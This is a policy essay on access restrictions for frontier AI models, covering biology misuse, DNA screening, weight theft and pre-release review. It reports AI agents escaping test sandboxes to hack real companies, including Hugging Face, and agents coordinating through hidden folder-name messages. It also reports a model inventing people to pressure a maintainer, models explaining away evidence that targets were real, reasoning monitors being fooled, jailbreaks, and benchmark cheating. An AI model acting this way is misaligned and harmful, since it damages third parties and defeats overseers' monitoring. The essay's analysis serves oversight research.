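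Open-weight models may be closer substitutes for closed ones in biology than in hacking. Guerra's team at RAND tested several and found their abilities "quite comparable" to those of the leading models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. If the team is right, M − S in the formula is small, and excluding someone from a closed model prevents little. Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5 suggests the gap is larger. Both could be right if open models match closed ones on general knowledge but not on the most complex research, where Anthropic thinks Fable 5 now beats some experts.

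Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, including some with ties to military institutions. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers blocked such work on stronger models. Anthropic judged that the two models' help was mostly clerical. The restriction limited the help the researcher got but did not exclude them. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application for work on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifier did not intervene, because the project's stated aim was to weaken a virus.

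Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of people and institutions, so outsiders can't check its account. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports some skepticism about the claims.

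Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to vetted users, since classifiers can't reliably identify intent from technical questions. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it runs a vetting program, but the poxvirus case supports the conclusion. Vetting has a similar weakness. The people in these cases were working scientists, so a check that someone has a real laboratory job would have admitted many of them. The provider would also have to judge the institution and the project.

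### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known dangerous agents and checking who is buying. RAND's strategy combines this screening with limits on information, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack quickly and identify who was behind it.

Screening DNA orders has an advantage over model restrictions because it works whichever model the customer used. A downloaded model gives advice but doesn't supply DNA. Laboratories also need new material for new projects, so suppliers can check them again with each order. Screening inconveniences fewer people, too. A student who asks Fable 5 about a virus may trigger a classifier, but will probably never order DNA.

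DNA screening also has a substitute problem, because customers turned away by one supplier can buy from another that doesn't screen. Screening compares orders with known agents, so it is also less reliable for new designs. Model restrictions can therefore still add protection. Suppose a model restriction stops half of all attackers and screening stops 80% of those who remain. Then 10% get through, compared with 20% under screening alone. The gain is smaller if the same people tend to get past both, as a government with its own laboratories could.

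Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state weapons program. Early detection and the threat of being identified might deter a state, so the best use of money depends partly on which attacker is the greater concern.

### Knowledge or hands-on skill

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have no consensus on how much risk AI adds in biology. Much of the disagreement is over whether would-be attackers mostly lack knowledge or practical skill. Restricting models could prevent a lot of harm if attackers lack knowledge, but if they lack skill, they would usually fail with or without a model.

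*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models already add to the danger. It calls for tests that measure whether a model can guide a user through the key elements of success. Anthropic has argued that an advanced model could supply tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists usually pass on in person. It could also help when something goes wrong, which a web page can't do.

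Hong and colleagues provide the best evidence that skill matters more, at least for novices using 2025 models. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that the final test in biology "is still and will be for a while in real lab work". He was talking about medicine, but weapons makers face the same test.

Both sides can cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. The cult had also tried to make biological weapons and failed, although it had money and trained scientists. Its failure suggests that resources and education don't guarantee success in the laboratory. But the cult might have succeeded with an expert adviser to point out its mistakes.

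The answer for biological misuse probably depends on the attacker's training. A novice who can't keep cells alive can do little with advanced advice. A person with some laboratory experience already has much of the practical skill and can better judge whether a model's answer is wrong, as Hong and colleagues point out. Restrictions may therefore prevent the most harm among people with some training, who are also the hardest to tell apart from legitimate scientists.

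Skill may become less of an obstacle if machines take over the laboratory work. Kauderer-Abrams says that using AI to automate such work is in its "very early innings". If automation succeeds, a novice could do more with a model's advice, and restricting the model would prevent more harm. Companies that run automated laboratories could also check their customers, as DNA suppliers do.

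## Which exposures does a restriction on customers leave unchanged?

A restriction on customers can reduce only the harm that people do through accounts. It does little about harm that a model causes while its developer is testing it, theft of the weights, or criminals who break into approved users' systems. It also doesn't take older models away from people who already have them. The most detailed evidence concerns testing. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests.

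### Tests that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. They switch off its classifiers to measure its full ability, and they rely on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to contain its actions.

In July, OpenAI ran the hacking benchmark ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. The AI agents ran in a sandbox without internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to get online. They then targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of solutions to their tasks. Using passwords and access codes that Hugging Face users had accidentally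 exposed, along with other flaws, they ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents in separate runs helped one another by leaving messages in folder names on the package server.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of the behavior to the test itself. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most agents already had the secret text that counted as an answer but believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

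Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks had already shown that models without safeguards could carry out such a hack. At the time, trusted access programs and safeguards were keeping that capability from the public, and Epoch thinks they had probably helped security overall. But these programs screen customers, and the research model had none, so stricter rules on customers could not have reduced this exposure.

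The restrictions on customers may even have slowed Hugging Face's response to the intruder. Fortune (2026) reported in July that its team tried to use a commercial model against the intruder, but switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai after the commercial model's safeguards obstructed their work. Vetted access to a stronger model might have helped if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand.

The security firm Irregular ran tests for all four developers in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Most of the other break-ins had a simpler cause, which was that the test environment had been left connected to the internet. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*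 (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. AAP reported a similar fault in a test of OpenAI's agents, and CTV News reported one at Meta. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* adds details about Meta's model from people familiar with the matter, and Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* covers the incident at Google.

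| Model in a test with the open connection | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name and got into a database |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed |
| Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company, and stopped on concluding that it was real |
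| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a flaw in another company's service and changed its internal systems |
| A Gemini model | Entered three companies with guessed or exposed login details and stopped each time |
| An OpenAI model | Attacked a real website whose address matched the fictional target's |

There may be other cases. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Google learned of its cases in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, but it did not make them public until The Wall Street Journal asked about them in September.

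Anthropic at first blamed the setup more than its models. But *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published in September, concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it more obvious that the target was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Restricting who the customers are changes neither an open internet connection nor a model's recklessness.

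Anthropic believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. An OpenAI case gives some reason to doubt this. In June, during an internal test, an agent looking up public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the agent saw unpublished statistics and file names but no personal data. OpenAI spotted the intrusion in August and told the government on September 10 by writing to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the Australian government is investigating why its systems missed the breach.

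Safeguards and better containment could have prevented some of these incidents. OpenAI estimates that its monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but the monitors were not running during that test. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. But one of its reasoning monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The companies already knew what to look for when they made these assessments, so the results probably overstate how well the tools would have worked.

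Developers must turn the classifiers off to measure what a model can do without them, so they need a network that is actually closed and someone who will stop the test when an alarm goes off. An alarm went off during an OpenAI test on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announces requirements for partners that test the company's unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

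Lawmakers have begun to treat developers' internal use of their models as a separate risk. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta in August about the dangers of running unreleased models with reduced safeguards. A government preview before release, like the one in the June executive order, doesn't remove these dangers, because developers run their own tests before the preview.

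### Stolen weights and insiders

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model, and avoids the classifiers, which run separately on the developer's servers. Because Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, a thief who copied the publicly sold one would also have the restricted one.

Theft of a model's weights adds to leakage in the formula for the harm a restriction prevents. Suppose a restriction on customers stops three quarters of the foreign intelligence services it targets, and each service it stops has a 20% chance of stealing the weights instead. Theft then raises leakage from 25% to 40%. Even if perfect identity checks stopped all of these services from becoming customers, leakage would still be 20%.

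An employee could also steal the weights without ever having to pass a customer check. Developers can reduce this risk by letting fewer employees read the weights, recording every access and limiting how fast data can leave. A speed limit is more useful for larger models because they take longer to copy. Developers of closed models don't publish the size of their weights, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes. A thief could copy that much in about 12 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the storage system limited outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, the copy would take about 52 days, giving staff much longer to notice. A thief who could compress the weights first would need less time.

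The Hugging Face incident also exposed weaknesses that a human thief could have used. By July 19, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and could reach the service that stores its cloud passwords. OpenAI later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, deleted the original copies and started changing the encryption keys. These are also access controls, but they apply to a company's staff and systems rather than its customers.

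### Approved users

Vetting lowers the chance that an organization is malicious when it applies, but it can't prevent an employee from turning to crime later or criminals from breaking into the organization's network. Someone who controls an employee's computer sends requests from the organization's usual internet address, perhaps through a session the employee has already opened, so address checks and security keys give much less protection.

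SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) shows how such an attacker might work. Google's investigators traced a campaign to someone, probably after money, who broke into an organization's cloud systems and then used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to build a group of agents. The agents stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. If the victim of such an attack belonged to a trusted access program, the attacker might also use the less restricted model. The damage could be considerable, because the middle level of safeguards stopped none of the simulated attacks in Anthropic's tests of its October program.

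An approved organization can also cause harm without intending to. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the UK government, would pass almost any vetting. In late July it ran 122 attempts at two simulated hacking challenges, using seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, 17 of which were by Mythos 5.

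In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the tests within an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's access rule worked as intended in this case, since it admitted a trustworthy tester, but the institute's precautions were too weak. In some attempts, a badly written prompt also led the agent to treat exceeding its limits as the only way to solve the task. The institute is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls.

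For ordinary members, a provider can similarly restrict what the model does after the customer passes the check. Anthropic did this by offering Mythos 5 to some businesses only inside its code-scanning product. A thief with one of those accounts could do much less than one with direct access to the model, but a defender who needs to test a live system could also do less.

### What excluded people already have

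A new restriction usually doesn't cover earlier models. Fortune (2026) reported that customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other less powerful models during the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Excluded customers also keep whatever they made before losing access, such as working exploits, lists of unpatched flaws or answers for training another model.

A developer can still add stronger classifiers to its older closed models or take them off sale. Extending Anthropic's biology classifiers to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 would have hindered the bird flu researcher who turned to those models, but it would also have caused more false alarms for other users.

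Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and run it with whatever precautions they choose, and no American access program covers them. Business Standard describes a test of Kimi K3 by the research firm Frontier Security, in a sandbox that blocked incoming connections but allowed outgoing ones. The model went online, found the test's solutions on the code-sharing site GitHub and copied them, without breaking into anything. The damage from such models depends mostly on how well other people have secured their systems.

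### Whether fewer customers mean fewer thefts and accidents

One could object that restricting customers also lowers these other exposures indirectly, because when a model has fewer users, its weights can be stored in fewer places and fewer agents run at any time.

Restricting customers can lower the risk of theft, because a model with fewer users needs fewer data centers. If a popular model runs in 20 data centers and thieves have a 1% chance per year of stealing it from each, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18%. With two data centers, it is about 2%. But a thief who bribes an employee or breaks into the research systems doesn't need a data center that serves customers, and one stolen copy is enough. Restricting only a model's most dangerous abilities doesn't reduce the risk of theft, since the weights behind Mythos 5 had to be wherever Fable 5 ran.

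The number of agents matters less than the conditions in which they run. In its first review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. The rate of unsanctioned actions in the British institute's tests was one in 12. The two rates are not directly comparable, but they show how much the rate can vary. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had only a few users, all at OpenAI.

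Customers could still cause many accidents, because there are so many of them. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public products could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If customers ran 1,000 times as many agents as the company's testers, and each agent was 100 times less likely to cause an incident, customers would cause ten times as many incidents as the testers. The true multiple is probably much lower, because few customers set their agents impossible hacking tasks.

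The British institute has seen no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing, but the developers have searched mainly their own tests and training runs. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records, mostly from tests and training runs, and found no other incidents as serious. The cases Willison (2026) collected in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* also come mostly from developers' own agents, including some that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website.

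A developer that withholds a model from the public can still run thousands of copies for its own research, so the number of customers may be a poor guide to how many agents are running. OpenAI did more to reduce the danger from its research model on July 25, when it stopped all training and internal use of the model.

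## Do access controls improve outside review or only delay it?

Outside review is the testing of a model by people who don't work for its developer. Under a restricted release, reviewers chosen by a developer or government can test the model before the public gets it. Everyone else has to wait, and some never get to test it. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026, a university researcher who wasn't on the list could not check the company's claims about it. The restriction improves review only if the chosen reviewers use the extra time to find serious problems and somebody then fixes them.

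### What reviewers need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an outside tester's access into contact with the model, information about it, and time. Time is the easiest of these to compare. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week is long enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but testers usually need longer to design tests for a new model or repeat tests that failed, so they may miss a dangerous ability.

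With black-box access, a tester can only send requests to the model and read what comes back. This can still reveal a lot if the developer supplies a version without trained refusals, turns off the classifiers and shows the model's reasoning. Otherwise the tester may not be able to tell whether the model couldn't do a task or refused to. Grey-box access also partly shows the model's internals, such as the probability it gave each possible next word. It may also let the tester train the model further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. White-box access lets a tester examine and change what happens inside the model.

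Knowing what the developer trained a model on helps a tester guess which dangerous abilities to look for. Full access to the developer's test results lets a tester check whether the developer published only its best runs.

Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and grey-box access for significant jumps in ability. They would consider white-box access when a model is a leap forward or when the decision to release it depends on the tests. By that standard, a government that delays a model's release until it has tested the model should have white-box access.

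Reviewers also need freedom to publish. If only the developer hears about a problem, the developer may fix it, but customers and other governments can't take it into account.

### The risks of letting reviewers in

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the work of a RUSI task force that consulted 39 experts. It describes a stalemate in which developers limit access for security reasons and testers then lack the information to do their work properly. Google, which has an interest in how much access testers get, supported the project, but people from testing organizations also took part.

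The task force lists seven risks. A reviewer, or someone who has broken into a reviewer's systems, could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from its answers, tamper with it, or pass on a jailbreak. Reviewers could expose secrets by accident, have their login details stolen, or keep their access after the work ends. Hurel and colleagues rate each risk separately for six kinds of access, so a developer can choose precautions that fit the test. For example, it can give a tester an account that expires and covers only what the test requires.

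Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by reviewers unlikely and the risks manageable. They also mention a more ordinary burden on the developer's staff, who have to set up the access and answer questions, often just before a release.

A reviewer's test can also harm outsiders, as the incidents at Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in the summer of 2026. The risk is greater when reviewers have the access they need most, because testers who turn off a model's safeguards must rely on the test environment to contain it. In October, AISI published an update on the security changes it has made since the incidents and the work that remains.

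### Few testers or many

Suppose a model has one serious flaw, such as a jailbreak that works on many kinds of request, and each tester has a 0.1% chance of finding it in any week. The chance that 50 testers all miss it in a given week is 0.999^50, or about 95%, so they have about a 5% chance of finding it each week and need about 20 weeks on average. With 5,000 testers, the chance that all of them miss it is under 1%, so somebody will almost certainly find it in the first week.

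But some of the 5,000 will be attackers. Suppose 50 are, and they are as skilled as the others but don't report what they find. Any of the other 4,950 who finds the flaw reports it, and the developer repairs it one week after the first report. With so many people looking, that report comes after about a fifth of a week on average, so the attackers have about 1.2 weeks to find the flaw. Together they have about a 5% chance of finding it each week, or roughly 6% over the whole period.

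The table compares this with a period in which only vetted testers have the model. It assumes that vetted testers leak nothing and that the developer repairs whatever they find before the public release. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Chance the flaw is still there at public release | Chance an attacker finds it before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Public release at once | 100% | 5.8% |
| Two-week restriction, nobody tests | 100% | 5.8% |
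| Two-week restriction, 50 testers | 90% | 5.3% |
| Twenty-week restriction, 50 testers | 37% | 2.1% |
| Two-week restriction, 50 testers who are each 20 times as likely to find the flaw | 13% | 0.8% |
| Public release at once, repair takes ten weeks | 100% | 40% |

A two-week restriction in which nobody tests the model only postpones the danger by two weeks. Letting 50 ordinary testers use the model during that time helps only slightly more. The restriction helps a lot if the 50 are much better at finding flaws than the average user, either because they are experts or because they can see what the public can't. Giving testers deeper access can therefore matter more than extending the restriction.

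Early discovery by the public works well when most people who find a flaw report it and the developer can fix it quickly, as it often can with a closed model, but badly when fixes are slow or there are many attackers. If 500 of the 5,000 were attackers, the chance in the first row would rise from 5.8% to about 45%. With an open-weight model, public discovery comes too late to protect the copies people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters most there.

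The example leaves out two things. A real model has many flaws, and repairing one leaves the rest. Testers also don't search independently. If 5,000 customers all try the same well-known tricks, they may find no more flaws than a few dozen people would, and a small group of experts may share blind spots.

### The American review framework

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for government testing. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials and using a classified set of tests. The order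 states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The 30 days include about 21 working days, enough to meet the European standard if testing starts on the first day. But the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public waits after that, so an independent researcher outside the partner group could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

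The administration finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended White House briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and developers must keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

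Developers would also have to limit their own employees' access during the 30 days, which should lower the risk of theft and of accidents inside the company. But if the limit covers the developer's safety researchers, government testers would be examining the model without some of the people who know it best.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This avoids a problem Charnock and colleagues raise, that a model can change so much after testing that the results no longer apply. But a serious fault found that late will be harder to repair.

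The framework leaves out open-weight models, although testing before release matters most for them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, can still examine them, as it did with Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the company published the weights. But that depended on Moonshot's cooperation, and the framework has no similar procedure for other open-weight developers.

There is a case for keeping the government's tests secret, since publishing them would show adversaries what it can detect, and developers could train their models to pass. Hiding the rules is harder to justify. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export law has long published its thresholds, such as the length of an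 encryption key, while the government's assessment methods have stayed classified.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government was still withholding the framework on September 10. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it remained unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

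CAISI gets some of what reviewers need. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. But Gold's (2026) *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that CAISI had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies whose models it tests.

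The public may also see less of CAISI's work. Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, wrote in June that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its reviews while the government implemented the order. CAISI has since published findings on Chinese models, so any pause didn't cover all its work, but customers of American companies would gain more from reports on American models than from these.

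### Two weeks with GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a restricted release before the framework existed. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch on June 26. At the government's request, OpenAI instead started with a small group and told the government who was in it. Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026) puts the group at about 20 partners, and Geo News' *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) reports that they were based in the United States.

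CAISI then ran more tests. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, after a 13-day limited release. The government has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests justified the wait. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not prepared for such reviews or hired the experts it needed, and called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

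The system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model, has the best evidence on what outside reviewers did with the time. Four private testing organizations had been looking for jailbreaks since June 3. An open launch on June 26 would have given them about 16 working days, and the delay extended that to about 24. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the monitor that screens answers and told them immediately how its classifiers had labeled each request. Real attackers don't get this information, so the testers could probe the safeguards more systematically than ordinary users could. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the launch.

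The UK AI Security Institute had similar access and also saw the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. In every round of testing, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as building exploits, and they seemed not to reduce the model's ability. OpenAI tried to fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The institute's quick success is good evidence that deep access helps reviewers find flaws. It also shows that the model probably went on sale with undiscovered jailbreaks, and that a slightly longer delay would not have removed them all.

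OpenAI doesn't say which repairs it made during the 13 days, so they may have added little. Some reviewers had already finished. The testing organization METR (2026) published its findings on June 26, the day the limited release began.

METR had access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, the strongest of the three models in the series, and could read its unedited reasoning. This was generous, but Charnock and colleagues would still class it as black-box access. METR tried to measure the length of the tasks, in hours of human work, that the model could complete half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden answers. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. More days of the same access might not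 have solved that problem.

METR signed a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its report. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about risk that rested on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also said that without deep access to the company's internal systems, nobody can check before release whether a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring.

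Other reviewers published results that a buyer could use. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, compared with more than 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of harmless ones. OpenAI's own tests found that the model responded safely to about 94% of the most severe biological prompts. The two tests used different prompts and scoring methods, but a buyer who read only OpenAI's figure would have had a more favorable view of the model's safeguards.

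Besides the cheating METR saw, reviewers noticed another warning sign. When the British institute gave the model an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The earlier incident was much milder, so the reviewers can't fairly be said to have predicted the break-in. But OpenAI already had a reason to contain the model more carefully, and outside review can't reduce harm if the developer doesn't act on such signs.

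### Reviewers outside the United States

The UK AI Security Institute has tested restricted American models before most people could use them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that by about the beginning of May the institute had tested both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview kept the public out but still allowed testing by the foreign testers best placed to assess it.

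That access depends on decisions in the United States. The June order against Anthropic covered foreign persons wherever they were, which on its face included British government testers. Under the new framework, a foreign institute might have to wait until the American government finished its 30 days, and might not get the model even then. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain didn't answer several requests.

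Excluding allies would mean losing a second opinion. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers praised Fable 5's safeguards, while the British institute got partway to a universal jailbreak. The findings could both be right, since strong safeguards can still have a weak point, but a government that heard only from its own testers would have missed one of them.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. On September 28 the institute reported that in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI may have known sooner, but customers who relied on the institute's published work had been using the model for more than three weeks before they could read the finding.

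### The case against waiting without a plan

Many people oppose open-ended restrictions because delaying a model's release doesn't make it safer if nobody is looking for its flaws. During the June shutdown, Anthropic fixed the bypass that Amazon had already reported, but its customers couldn't look for others. The chosen testers had missed that bypass before the public release, which shows that a larger group of users can find problems that a small one overlooks.

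When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, it said that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and everyone else who needs them (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026)). OpenAI has a commercial reason to object, since it loses sales during a delay. De Mooy, who has no such stake, worries about who gets left out. Nobody had published the criteria for the government's list of approved organizations, and researchers, small companies and civil society groups have little chance of negotiating a place on such a list.

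Secret selection could also weaken review by favoring agreeable reviewers. The Center for American Progress warns that the government could give early access to its political allies. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but without published criteria, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had. A reviewer who expects to need access to the next model may also hesitate to criticize the current one.

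### The case for a delay with an end date

De Mooy accepts that governments can reasonably test powerful models before release. She wants them to publish the categories of ability that trigger a review, limit how long it lasts, and let the developer release the model when the time runs out. Officials who wanted to extend the restriction would have to name their legal authority and give reasons. Developers could appeal. Governments would also publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

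This would give reviewers a deadline and the government a reason to start promptly. The deadline could also force the release of a dangerous model if the review was slow, so the power to extend it has to work in practice. In the same plan, the government could name outside testers in advance, give them 20 working days with a version of the model without safeguards, and guarantee that the developer could remove confidential details from their reports but not their conclusions. Naming the testers would let readers judge how independent they are.

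After release, a developer needs a way for the much larger group of users to report what they find. Anthropic set one up when Fable 5 returned in July, on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws and often pay for them. In the invented example, a bounty helps if it persuades people to report a flaw they would otherwise have kept quiet about or sold. A bounty can't do much for a model that only a few partners can use.

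Anthropic also published a first draft of the common scale for rating jailbreaks that it is developing with other companies. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
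- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

The sum determines the level. Reviewers can then raise the level if the jailbreak looks worse than its score, but they can't lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it gets CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

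A shared scale would have given Anthropic and the government specific scores to argue about in June. By Anthropic's account, weaker, publicly available models could do everything Amazon's bypass achieved, so the bypass would probably have scored CJS-0. Officials who disagreed could have said which score was wrong and tested it. But Anthropic wrote the scale just after that dispute, and its most important rule favors the company's side.

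The rule is sensible because it measures the same thing as marginal risk. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been severe, but today the same jailbreak would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. The scale also shares the weakness of marginal risk, since the rating of an unrepaired jailbreak will fall as open-weight models improve, even though an attacker can do just as much damage with it as before.
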